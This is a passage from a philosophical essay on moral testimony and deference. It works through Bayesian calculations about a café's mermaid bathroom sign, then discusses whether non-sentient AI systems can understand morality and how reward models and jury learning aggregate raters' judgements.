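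Pearlman and Williams don't want hearers to skip individuals and go straight to the consensus, because people also want others to listen to them and take them seriously. But it is hard to see how the owner could rely on a consensus without sometimes telling a person that most people like them disagree with them. She can at least do this politely and still believe what the person says about their own experience.

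In the café, the two customers disagree less than they seem to. One says the sign hurts them and the other says it delights them, and both can be true. The owner needs to suspend belief only about whether the sign is demeaning. The customers may see that differently because strangers have treated them differently. She still knows that the sign hurts at least one person and that a plain one would deprive the other of only a little pleasure, so her choice is easy. If a third customer told her that plain signs hurt them, she would have to judge for herself which harm was worse.

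## How far testimony should move belief and action

The customer's testimony may leave the café owner slightly suspicious of the sign, nearly certain that it is harmful, or somewhere in between, and she may take it down at any of these levels of confidence. Bayesian philosophers describe beliefs as degrees of confidence and use the rules of probability to work out how evidence should change them. They have asked how much an expert's word should change a listener's confidence. They mostly discuss things like weather forecasts, but their formulas also show what a listener has to assume about a speaker before a moral claim should change her mind.

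### The expert principle

Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and let P(H) be the hearer's probability for it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). P(H | R) is her probability for H on the supposition that R is true. The expert principle says:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is *x*) = *x*

Roussos (2020) explains in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that many philosophers follow Haim Gaifman in defining an expert as anyone whose probability a person would adopt just from learning what it was. For example, someone who treats a weather app as an expert and sees that it gives a 30 per cent chance of rain should be 30 per cent confident of rain, whatever she thought before.

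That definition doesn't help anyone find an expert, but a forecaster can qualify as one by being calibrated. She is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Roussos thinks it is often reasonable to treat real experts as if they were calibrated, because people usually do better with an expert's probability than with their own guess. Moral advisers have no such record, so a hearer needs some other reason to prefer their judgement to her own.

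The principle also applies only if the hearer has no inadmissible evidence. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls evidence admissible if the hearer should go on deferring after learning it. If the owner found out that the customer ran a rival café and wanted to embarrass her, she would have a defeater, and the principle would no longer apply. Gallow thinks that the expert's own evidence should usually be admissible. It would be odd if an expert deserved deference only as long as the hearer didn't know the expert's evidence.

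Peter seems to have broken this rule. The women told him what they had noticed about an applicant, and he trusted their judgement less because he couldn't see it as sexism. If they deserved his trust before they explained, his failure to follow the explanation was not a good reason to trust them less. He would have had a good reason if the explanation had revealed a mistake, for instance that they had confused the applicant with somebody else.

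### Two kinds of expert

In "Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance" (2004), Ned Hall distinguished database-experts, who have more evidence, from analyst-experts, who are better at weighing it. A consultant who phones the night nurse to ask how a patient is doing treats the nurse as a database-expert. If the nurse reads out the patient's chart and asks what it means, the nurse is treating the consultant as an analyst-expert.

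The formula for a database-expert is the expert principle as it stands, and it assumes that she already knows everything relevant that the hearer knows. An analyst-expert may know less than the hearer, so the hearer has to ask what the expert would think given the hearer's own evidence, E:

P(H | E, and the expert's probability for H given E is *x*) = *x*

Hall's distinction roughly matches the one between impure and pure deference. A hearer who defers to a database-expert lacks information, so her deference is impure. If she and the speaker share all the non-moral information and she still defers, she must think the speaker weighs it better, so her deference is pure.

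The customer is mainly a database-expert, since they know what it is like to be on the receiving end of such signs. But suppose the owner knows that a non-binary artist designed the mermaid. The customer's opinion doesn't take this into account, so the owner can't simply adopt it. She should mention the artist and ask whether that makes a difference. The women in Peter's house are mainly analyst-experts. If an applicant made a remark to Peter when no women were in the room, Peter has more evidence than they do, but he should still ask them what it shows.

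Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about whether there are moral analyst-experts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to a more general suspicion of deferring to an equal, someone no more likely than oneself to be right. This explanation is plausible for two friends who have read the same studies about meat, but it doesn't fit Peter, who has good evidence that he isn't the women's equal on this subject.

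### Evidence that the speaker cannot put into words

By stating a verdict, a speaker can also give others the benefit of evidence he could not describe. Roussos recalls an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. He might come away 0.7 confident that it is green, 0.25 that it is blue and 0.05 that it is violet. Looking at the cloth has given him good reason for these numbers, but no sentence captures exactly how it looked. If a friend in the next room asks, he can't give her his evidence, but he can give her a usable answer by telling her that the cloth is probably green.

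When an experienced nurse says that a family has had enough for one day, her verdict is evidence even if she can't say what she noticed. What she has seen affects her verdict, and she is more likely to say so when it is true than when it is false.

Roussos proposes that a hearer should treat an expert's report like Jeffrey's glimpse of the cloth. She sets her probability for the claim to the expert's and then adjusts her other beliefs to fit. For any other claim Y, her new probability is:

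P(Y | H) × *x* + P(Y | not H) × (1 − *x*)

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 0.5 chance that some non-binary people avoid her café if the sign is harmful, and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. If she is 0.05 confident that the sign is harmful, she should be 0.12 confident that some are staying away. If she then adopts 0.9 confidence that the sign is harmful from someone she treats as an expert, her confidence that some are staying away should rise to 0.46.

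The rule relies on connections between claims that the hearer already accepts. The owner doesn't know whether the mermaid being harmful makes a replacement sign saying "Whatever, just wash your hands" more likely to be harmful, so she learns nothing about the replacement from the customer's verdict. Such connections are one way to describe what a person lacks when she believes a moral claim without understanding it.

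### A worked example with the bathroom sign

The expert principle is too strong when the speaker is a stranger who may be wrong. The owner can instead use Bayes' rule to treat the customer's word as limited evidence. The following numbers are invented. "Harmful" means that the sign demeans non-binary people in general, which one customer's hurt feelings suggest but don't prove.

Before anyone complains, the owner thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the sign is harmful. A person with the relevant experience would call it harmful with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. After one complaint, her probability should be:

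(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.17

Since 0.8 is four times 0.2, each independent complaint multiplies the odds by four. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 4 to 19 after one complaint, 16 to 19 after two, and 64 to 19 after three.

| What the owner hears | Probability that the sign is harmful |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| One complaint | 0.17 |
| A second, independent complaint | 0.46 |
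| A third, independent complaint | 0.77 |
| One complaint, and a friend who merely repeats it | 0.17 |
| One complaint, from a person picked out of ten because they objected | 0.056 |

The friend adds nothing because he would have said the same thing whether or not the sign was harmful. Lee, Robson and Sinclair's *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence* makes the general point that extra speakers add little to moral testimony if they aren't independent of each other.

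The last row is less obvious. Suppose an employee who wants the sign gone knows ten non-binary customers. He asks them one by one until somebody objects, then brings that person to the owner without saying what anyone else told him. If the sign is harmful, he will almost certainly find an objector. But even if it is harmless, the chance that at least one of the ten would object is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Once the owner knows how he chose this person, the complaint should hardly change her mind, because he would probably have found one either way. She would learn far more if she knew what all ten thought. If one objected and nine told her the sign was fine, she could be almost sure it was harmless. Selection can also hide complaints, as Táíwò's point about who gets into the room implies.

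Bayes' rule can also handle the testimony of the second customer, who loved the mermaid. If that customer is just as reliable and says the sign is harmless, the odds fall by a factor of four and the owner is back at 0.05. The expert principle cannot handle this case. Roussos notes that nobody can adopt two different probabilities for the same claim, and that a hearer who adopts one after the other ends up with the last speaker's probability.

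But the result depends heavily on the owner's starting point, and Roussos asks why a beginner's guess should matter so much. She may never have considered whether a mermaid could hurt anyone, in which case someone else has made up the 0.05 for her. Even if it is her real opinion, it may rest only on her seeing nothing wrong with the sign, and she would probably have seen nothing wrong with a harmful one. If she started at 0.2, one complaint would take her to 0.5, slightly higher than she would get from 0.05 after two complaints. Thomas's advice that outsiders shouldn't give their own first guess much weight therefore makes about as much difference as an additional witness.

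### Acting before believing

After one complaint, the owner should still think the sign is probably harmless. Whether she should take it down depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose leaving up a harmful sign is ten times as bad as removing a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the sign is harmful, the expected loss from leaving it up is 10*p*, and the expected loss from removing it is 1 − *p*. Removal is better when *p* is above 1/11, or about 0.09. She should therefore remove the sign after one complaint from a customer who wasn't selected for objecting, which brings *p* to 0.17, but not after one from the person her employee picked out, which brings it only to 0.056.

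This is actional deference without belief, and it can be unreasonable when the stakes are different. In the children's hospital, removing the mermaid might be as bad as leaving up a harmful sign. The threshold for removing it would then be 0.5, and even two independent complaints would fall just short. Likewise, if Peter thinks turning away a decent man is as bad as admitting a sexist one, he would need to think the charge more likely true than false before acting on it. If the women discussed an applicant over dinner before voting, five vetoes may be little better evidence than one.

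But the owner has to estimate how badly the sign would hurt people, and hearers tend to be bad at imagining that. If she thinks of the harm as a mild irritation, only twice as bad as losing the joke, the threshold rises to 1/3 and she will leave the sign up. So she should ask the customer how bad the harm is, as well as whether the sign is harmful. The answer about how bad it is may matter more, and it is also the one on which the customer's experience gives them most authority.

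Some pessimists can accept part of this reasoning. Lee and colleagues distinguish between using testimony to form a moral judgement and using it to check one the hearer already holds. Two historians who have studied the same sources may disagree about whether Richard III killed the princes in the Tower. Each can treat the disagreement as a sign that she herself may have misread the evidence, and become less confident without switching sides. Lee and colleagues argue that the usual objections to moral testimony, such as its failure to bring understanding, apply to forming a new judgement but not to doubting an old one. Peter could therefore become less sure that an applicant is innocent even if he thinks it irresponsible to believe the man guilty on the women's word. He might then conclude that he doesn't know whether the vetoes are unjust, and that uncertainty is a poor reason for moving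 out.

### Enoch's argument from risk

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, uses the risk of acting wrongly to defend moral deference in general. The argument, which he summarises in a version titled *Moral deference*, can be set out in four steps:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes another person is more likely than the hearer to judge a moral question correctly.
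3. In some of these cases, the hearer will run less risk of acting wrongly if she follows that person's judgement than if she follows her own.
4. So, if other things are equal, she ought to follow it.

Enoch concludes that deference is sometimes required and can even be admirable. For example, a legislator might have voted for three wars and come to regret each vote, while a colleague opposed all three from the start. If the legislator is inclined to vote for a fourth war tomorrow, insisting on her own judgement would be self-indulgent, because other people will die if she is wrong.

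Howell's objection is limited. He allows that deferring might almost always be right for someone who can't easily find the answer herself, because she would otherwise be likely to do something impermissible. Deferring could still be worse than reaching the same answer on her own. This is compatible with Enoch's conclusion, since someone can be right to defer and still have reason to wish she hadn't needed to.

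A more serious difficulty is that minimising the *chance* of wrongdoing ignores how bad the wrong would be. Suppose a doctor thinks it 60 per cent likely that telling a patient the truth tonight would be slightly unkind, and 40 per cent likely that keeping quiet would be a grave betrayal. She is less likely to do wrong if she keeps quiet, but that seems the worse choice. Advocates of moral hedging say that people who are unsure about moral principles should consider both how likely each principle is to be true and how strong its reasons for acting are. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) defends a moderate form of this view. Enoch's first premise is more plausible if it also takes seriousness into account, as the calculation about the sign did.

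Even then, the argument concerns only what people do. It gives the owner a reason to take the sign down, but no separate reason to believe that it is harmful. It also doesn't always favour the speaker when there is doubt. "Better safe than sorry" is good advice in the mermaid case, but Peter risks wronging somebody whichever way he votes. Finally, the argument applies to any reliable source, including Howell's imaginary app, so a speaker's experience matters to the argument only where it makes the speaker more reliable.

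Enoch explains the unease about moral deference through the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. Philosophers say that someone cares about the good *de re* if she cares about the particular things that are good, such as a friend's happiness, and *de dicto* if she cares about doing what is good, whatever that turns out to be. People who defer can seem to care only in the second way. Enoch adds that the same unease arises with any opaque evidence, meaning evidence that a moral claim is true which doesn't reveal why. The customer's unexplained verdict is opaque, but the owner already cares about not demeaning her customers, so her concern is still *de re*.

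### When one group does not listen

The calculations so far assume that the hearer gives the speaker's evidence some weight. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) uses computer simulations to study what happens when a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's testimony. Wu wants to explain some standpoint theorists' claim that people with less power sometimes know more about the world in general as well as about their own position.

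The simulated people, or agents, have to find out which of two options works better. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is somewhat better, but the agents know only that it is either better or worse than A by a certain amount. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better and tries it if that confidence is above 0.5. She then shares her result with the others, and agents update by Bayes' rule on the results they accept. For example, if B works 60 per cent of the time, an agent who is 0.7 confident that it is better and sees it succeed once moves to 0.78. Trying A teaches nobody anything new, so an agent whose confidence in B falls below 0.5 stops producing evidence about it.

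Wu divides the agents into two groups that differ only in whose results they use. Marginalised agents use everyone's results, while dominant agents use only their own group's. Wu ran each version of the model 10,000 times, with 3 to 18 agents, of whom between a sixth and two thirds were marginalised.

The marginalised agents were more likely than the dominant agents to discover that B was better. They also discovered it sooner and chose B more often along the way. The first result is nearly built into the model. Marginalised agents hear everything dominant agents hear, so they can't stay stuck on A while the dominant group keeps testing B, but the reverse can happen.

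More surprisingly, marginalised agents also found the truth more often than agents in a community where everyone listened to everyone, at least when the problem took more than about three rounds to solve. Wu's explanation is that if B happens to fail several times at the start, a community that shares every result may quickly abandon it. Dominant agents hear fewer results, so they are slower to give up on B, and the marginalised agents benefit from their continued trials. The dominant group and the community as a whole were slower and found the truth less often than they would have with full listening.

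Wu also tried two variations. In one, agents were more likely to be linked to members of their own group. Marginalised agents still found the truth more often than dominant agents, even when they had fewer sources, but they could lose their speed advantage. In the other, the dominant group discounted the marginalised group's results instead of ignoring them. Both groups then always ended up with the same belief, but the marginalised group reached it sooner, and the whole community took longer than one in which no results were discounted.

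These results don't support the premise that experience teaches something of moral weight, because Wu's marginalised agents have no special experience. They face the same problem as everyone else, which Wu lists as a limitation, along with there being only two groups. In Toole's terms, the model describes an advantage of social position that needs no consciousness-raising. The agents also get clear feedback about whether an option worked, which people rarely get about a moral claim. They pass on results rather than verdicts, so the model is better evidence for listening than for deferring. In Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman, who introduced models of this type to the philosophy of science, considers the more general problem of how hard it is to know when a network model fits a real social system.

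Wu rejects the idea that a community should ignore some of its members so that those members can learn more. Ignoring them would be unjust, and the community as a whole would know less.

### What the numbers leave out

When people decide whom to trust, they care about more than the probability that a speaker is right. Lee and colleagues imagine Sally and Bertie, who are equally reliable about morality and equally honest. Both say that eating meat is wrong, but Sally never eats it, while Bertie lives on steak and invests in factory farms. Because they are equally reliable, Bayes' rule gives their testimony the same weight. Lee and colleagues think Bertie's should count for less, though they admit that not everyone shares this intuition. They suggest that moral inquiry aims not only at agreement but also at getting people to act rightly together, which listening to Bertie doesn't help to do.

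Their explanation gives a reason not to cooperate with Bertie, but it doesn't show that he is any less likely to be right about meat. In real life, hypocrisy is often evidence against a person's testimony, because someone who ignores his own moral judgements may not have thought about them carefully. A hearer who knows that Bertie has thought carefully about his has no reason left to think his testimony weaker than Sally's, though she may still prefer Sally's company.

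The calculations also leave out the relationship between the owner and the customer. The customer gave the owner their word, not just evidence about the sign, and according to the argument from respect, she may owe them belief partly for that reason. A fair-minded owner could follow the calculations, take the sign down, and tell the customer that she still thinks they are probably wrong. She would have done what they asked, but they might reasonably feel that she hadn't trusted them.

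Trust also changes over time, but the worked example fixes the customer's reliability in advance. If the customer becomes a regular, the owner will learn how carefully they use words like "harmful" and whether they admit mistakes. She may come to believe them on much less evidence than she would want from a stranger. Bayes' rule can represent this as higher reliability, but if her first response is to ask how many other people agree with them, the customer may never tell her enough to justify it.

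## Whether a machine without the experience can know what matters

The café owner has never been non-binary, but she has presumably been laughed at, and she can draw on that when she tries to understand the customer. An AI system that feels nothing would be an outsider to every felt experience and would depend on what people have said and written about such experiences. Some philosophers think that such a system could never understand morality.

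Whether present AI systems have experiences is disputed. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that no account of consciousness is universally accepted, and that philosophers still debate whether the most advanced systems are even agents. The argument against machine understanding therefore applies only if a system has no experiences.

### Moral zombies

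In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It complains about the weather and cries at sad films, but feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity or betray their friends without ever feeling empathy or guilt, and compares algorithms to them. She argues that nothing can be a moral agent without sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Part of her argument concerns understanding:

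1. Moral understanding requires understanding what it means to inflict pain.
2. Only a being that has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it.
3. Algorithms have never felt pain.
4. So algorithms have no moral understanding.

Véliz also follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that the woman's pain is its reason for moving. She writes that for an AI system that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number for each one's weight.

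Véliz can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it about rocks either, so she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says algorithms are sentient. That was reasonable for the programs she discusses, which play chess, filter spam or find customers for low-quality colleges. Current chatbots can also talk about feelings, but they learned to do so from the writing of people who have them, so their talk is weak evidence about whether they feel anything.

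Véliz's argument about understanding depends on how we read the phrase "what it means to inflict pain." If it refers to knowing what pain is like, only a being that has felt pain can understand it, much as Mary had to see red to know what seeing red is like. But Véliz still has to show that moral understanding requires this knowledge. If the phrase refers to knowing that pain is bad for people, how bad it is and what it does to their lives, moral understanding surely requires that knowledge, but a being might learn all of it from others.

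Véliz also allows that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because a general sense of pain and pleasure is enough. This is sensible, but it makes the gap between human outsiders and machines look smaller. The manager who thought of sickness in pregnancy as a nuisance had a general sense of pain, and it misled him. He needed his employee to tell him how bad her sickness was, and she could tell a machine too.

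The nearest human parallel is people born unable to feel physical pain. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported that such people gave lower estimates than others of how much various injuries would hurt, but judged pain from facial expressions about as well. People generally accept that they can understand why hurting others is wrong. Their case shows that someone can learn a lot about a kind of suffering without having felt it, but it doesn't refute Véliz, because they still know fear and grief.

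### Moral agents without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that is a moral agent but isn't conscious. She argues that they could succeed in principle, because moral agency requires four capacities that don't depend on consciousness. These are acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding morality. She doesn't claim that any existing system has all four.

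Semler says that when we think about someone else's pain, we use a third-personal concept of it. A robot could have that concept without the first-personal one. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

The list is slightly incomplete, because the manager knew everything on it and still misjudged how bad the sickness was. But a machine could also learn roughly how much people mind different forms of suffering from many reported comparisons like the interrogated man's, between beatings and sleeplessness, even though it minds none of them.

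Semler also answers an argument by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies colours. Rodogno says she could not grasp why some colours make people feel calm, because that depends on how they look. Semler replies that she could learn that blue is calming, and even how it affects the brain. This seems right, but somebody who could see had to notice the effect first. A machine might likewise depend on people with the relevant experience to notice a new wrong first. In 1960 it would have found little written about sexual harassment under any name. It could not have started from its own shame and fear, as Carmita Wood and other women later did, though it might have noticed a pattern if enough women had written down what happened to them.

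Semler finds that none of the abilities on Hills's list for moral understanding requires consciousness. Someone who accepts Hills's account therefore can't rule out machine understanding just because machines feel nothing. Véliz would probably reject the account, since she thinks that morality can't be written down as rules and that machines can follow only instructions. Her example is a program that tries never to make people cry and so has to treat vaccinating children as an exception. Other critics make the same point, and Semler replies that it is about how people program machines, not about consciousness. That reply is more persuasive now than it would have been twenty years ago, because language models learn from examples instead of a rulebook.

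Semler defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. If a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and so helps, she thinks it has acted for a moral reason. In Enoch's terms, this robot cares about the good only *de dicto*, as whatever turns out to be right, though nothing in Semler's account prevents a robot from wanting the stranger in particular to be safe. Véliz would say that a desire nobody feels isn't really caring. But she also says that psychopaths know what other people think is right and wrong, and can report it, without any moral conviction, which suggests that knowing doesn't require caring. A machine like that might be a well-informed adviser, although people would have good reason to be nervous about letting it act on its own.

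Whether responsibility requires consciousness is a separate question. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) attributes to Neil Levy the view that responsibility requires only that information be available for reasoning and action, not that anything feel a certain way, and disputes it. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. Véliz fears that if people treat algorithms as responsible, those who build harmful ones will escape blame. That risk is a good reason to keep blaming the builders, but it isn't evidence about what an algorithm can know.

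### What language models pick up about feelings

Language models learn mostly from text, so testing them can partly show how much of felt experience people have put into words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Seven scales covered qualities such as how good or bad a word's meaning is and how exciting it is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five covered action with parts of the body, such as the hands. On each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence of lower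 agreement.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models did well at rating whether things are good or bad. Even GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, gave ratings that correlated 0.90 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. On sensations inside the body, GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, by 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations, while GPT-4 fell short by only 0.11. GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales related to vision. Photographs can give a model some information about how a rose looks, but nobody has a similar way to give it the feeling of a burn.

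These results give Semler some support, since whether something is good or bad for people matters more to most moral questions than which part of the body it involves. But the test was easy in that almost anyone who can read knows torture is bad, and the researchers didn't ask how a week without sleep compares with a beating.

The four models are also old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was given 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind. Compared with people, the models produced many more word associations and far fewer emotions and internal states. The researchers then measured how closely each model matched people in the kinds of answer each word prompted. The best model's correlation was about 0.37,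 while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better. The original participants had answered in German, which might explain part of the gap, but an experiment based on another study gave similar figures, 0.33 and 0.91.

The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly they related 751 nouns to things such as emotion, morality and touch. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. So the models seem to have much of the relevant information but often leave it out unless asked. They may lack something more like the trained attention of the women in Peter's house than like feeling. A model might correctly say how bad pregnancy sickness is when asked, but not mention it when a manager asks for help with the staff rota. That is a guess, because listing what comes to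 mind for a noun is very different from giving advice.

More reports can fill some of the gaps. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, further on people's ratings of sensations and actions. The similarity between how the model and people arranged English concepts rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised it to 0.577. But a version trained on questions and answers improved much less when it had to give ratings. A person who came to understand a sensation could presumably use that understanding in either format, so the training may have taught the model something narrower than that.

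### What it could learn from testimony alone

The interrogated man's four kinds of claim show where a machine's lack of experience would matter. A machine can learn what the week was like only in a limited sense. It can describe the voices he heard well enough to help a doctor or a judge. Cath thinks a reader can learn something of what war is like from a veteran's book, but that reader has been frightened before. A machine that has never felt anything would know many truths about the week without knowing what any part of it was like.

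A machine could do better at judging how bad the man's suffering was. It can learn how he ranked it, how other prisoners ranked theirs, and what people will give up to avoid such treatment. It can't check these reports against any suffering of its own, but such checks often mislead human listeners.

To judge *whether it was a wrong*, a machine could also read about consent and purpose. If Vanello is right, it would miss part of what victims understand, but so would a historian or judge who had never suffered such a wrong. To judge *what should be done*, it would mainly need to reason well about emergencies and how officials abuse exceptions.

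So the experience a machine lacks matters most to the claim with the least direct bearing on what anyone should do. Véliz seems right that a machine without feelings would not know what pain is like, but this doesn't show that the machine couldn't know what matters about pain.

### How it differs from a human outsider

A person can understand an unfamiliar pain by comparing it with one they have felt, which a machine without experience cannot do. It may therefore accept claims that would seem false to any human reader, such as that passing a kidney stone feels like a light bruise, unless it has read enough to know better. But it also has no pleasure of its own to mislead it, as Carl had, and no comfort to make it underestimate pain, although it can learn both mistakes from what people write.

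A machine has also read far more testimony than any person could. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take a person 20,000 years to read. The café owner had one customer's word, while a machine may have read thousands of complaints about similar signs. But many of those complaints may repeat each other, and people who never write anything down are missing, which is Táíwò's problem on a larger scale. Asking several machines doesn't help much either, because their agreement adds little independent evidence. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

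It is also unclear whether a machine can trust or respect anyone. The reasons Jones and Enoch give for deferring could apply to any machine that makes decisions, but the trust Pearlman and Williams describe is harder for a machine to have. A machine could treat a speaker's word as settling the matter, but if it feels nothing, it can't feel betrayed when the speaker turns out to be wrong. It could take a customer's complaint seriously in every decision, but the customer might still doubt that this was respect. It is hard to see how a machine could bear witness in Thomas's sense, except by passing on what the sufferer said.

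Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with Semler that moral agents needn't be conscious, and thinks an artificial system could respond to moral reasons. But he argues that many such systems would not be responsible for what they do, because they rely on moral deference. This is a stricter standard than most people apply to each other, since the café owner is surely responsible for taking down her sign even though she did it on the customer's word. The standard is more plausible for a machine that has taken all its moral views from other people, unlike the owner, who already cared about not hurting her customers before anyone complained.

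Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that some decisions should be left to humans even if non-conscious machines become genuine moral agents. Humans can be harmed and can feel emotions, while these machines could not, and she thinks this matters where a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility. Her argument doesn't rely on humans making better decisions. If a chain of cafés let a machine handle complaints about its signs, the machine might reach the right answer every time, but a customer who wanted the owner to know how the sign had made them feel could still reasonably complain that nobody had listened.

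## How AI systems learn values from people whose experience they lack

If the café owner had asked a chatbot about the mermaid before she put up her sign, its answer would have depended partly on what people had written about such signs. It would also have depended on raters, the people who judge a chatbot's answers to help train it. Probably very few of them would have been non-binary.

### From comparisons to a reward

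Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe what was then the most popular way of training language models on people's judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text, and then takes three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
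2. The developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to their choices. It gives every answer a single number, its reward.
3. The developer trains the first model, by trial and error, to give answers with higher rewards.

The usual formula for the second step makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

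If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 makes it 0.73, and a difference of 3 makes it 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the owner's question. Answer A calls the mermaid friendly and fun. Answer B warns that some non-binary people find such signs demeaning, and suggests a plain one. Nine raters have never thought about the matter and prefer A. The tenth is non-binary and prefers B. The formula fits these choices best if the probability of preferring A is 0.9, which makes A's reward about 2.2 higher than B's. Because each answer has only one reward, the model can represent the tenth rater's choice only as random error, as if that rater had clicked the wrong button. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answer A, and hiring a thousand raters with the same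 mix of backgrounds would not change that.

Pooling raters' choices does less damage when those who lack the experience don't lean the same way. If nine tenths of a large group chose at random and the tenth with the experience always chose B, B would win 55 per cent of the comparisons and get the higher reward. Pooling goes wrong when people without the experience tend to make the same mistake, as people who are not in pain do when they judge the pain of others.

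In such cases, the ten judgements taken together can even support the view of the one person with the relevant experience. In the earlier calculation, that person's complaint multiplied the odds of harm by four. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people without the experience call a harmless sign harmless 95 per cent of the time, and a harmful one harmless 90 per cent of the time, because they seldom notice the problem. If they judge independently, nine such verdicts multiply the odds of harm by (0.90 ÷ 0.95)⁹, or about 0.61. All ten verdicts together multiply the odds by about 2.5, which raises the owner's probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.11. That is just enough to justify taking the sign down, even though the vote is nine to one for keeping it.

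### What raters disagree about

Researchers first studied this problem closely in programs that detect abusive comments, whose developers commonly treat the majority vote of several raters as the correct answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that this hides the views of groups with few raters. Older adults, for example, can see remarks about ageing differently from the mostly younger people who do such work online. Raters also disagree often. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement scores of 27 per cent for a well-known collection of emotion ratings and 46 per cent for one of hate speech, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

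Some disagreement among people who rate text for offensiveness comes from missing facts rather than unshared experience. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a 2019 study in which raters were less likely to find African American English offensive if the researchers told them that a text was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Experience also doesn't always make raters quicker to condemn a text. The paper cites a 2016 finding that less experienced raters were more likely than experienced ones to call something hate speech.

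### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method in which a developer explicitly chooses whose judgements count. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each scored by five of 17,280 raters from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). They trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment, much as Netflix might predict what a customer will think of a film.

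The developer then fills a jury, usually of twelve, by specifying kinds of people, such as a Black woman or a conservative man. The program picks matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this many times with different raters and reports the median. The developer can also reserve seats depending on the subject, for instance four for women when a comment appears under an article about women's rights. The program can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

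Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives each comment one score. For Black raters, the standard model was off by 1.12 points and jury learning by 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 content moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of their designs. The proportion of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and about 14 per cent of verdicts changed. Seven moderators said they had considered whether a group had relevant experience or knowledge. The changed verdicts tended to be on comments that had divided the raters. There was no independent answer about which comments were toxic, so the 14 per cent shows how much the choice of jury matters but not whether the new verdicts were better.

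Being on the jury gives a person much less influence than deference would. In this study, a comment counted as toxic if its average score was at least 1. If one juror gives a comment 4 because she knows what it is like to receive such remarks, and the other eleven give it 0, the average is 0.33 and the comment stays up. Four jurors would have to give it 3 to reach the threshold if the rest still gave it 0. Somebody has to decide how many seats people with relevant experience should get, and on which subjects. Van Lier and colleagues call this kind of problem the challenge of authority selection, or who may legitimately choose a system's values when not everyone can take part.

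### Predicting what the targeted group would say

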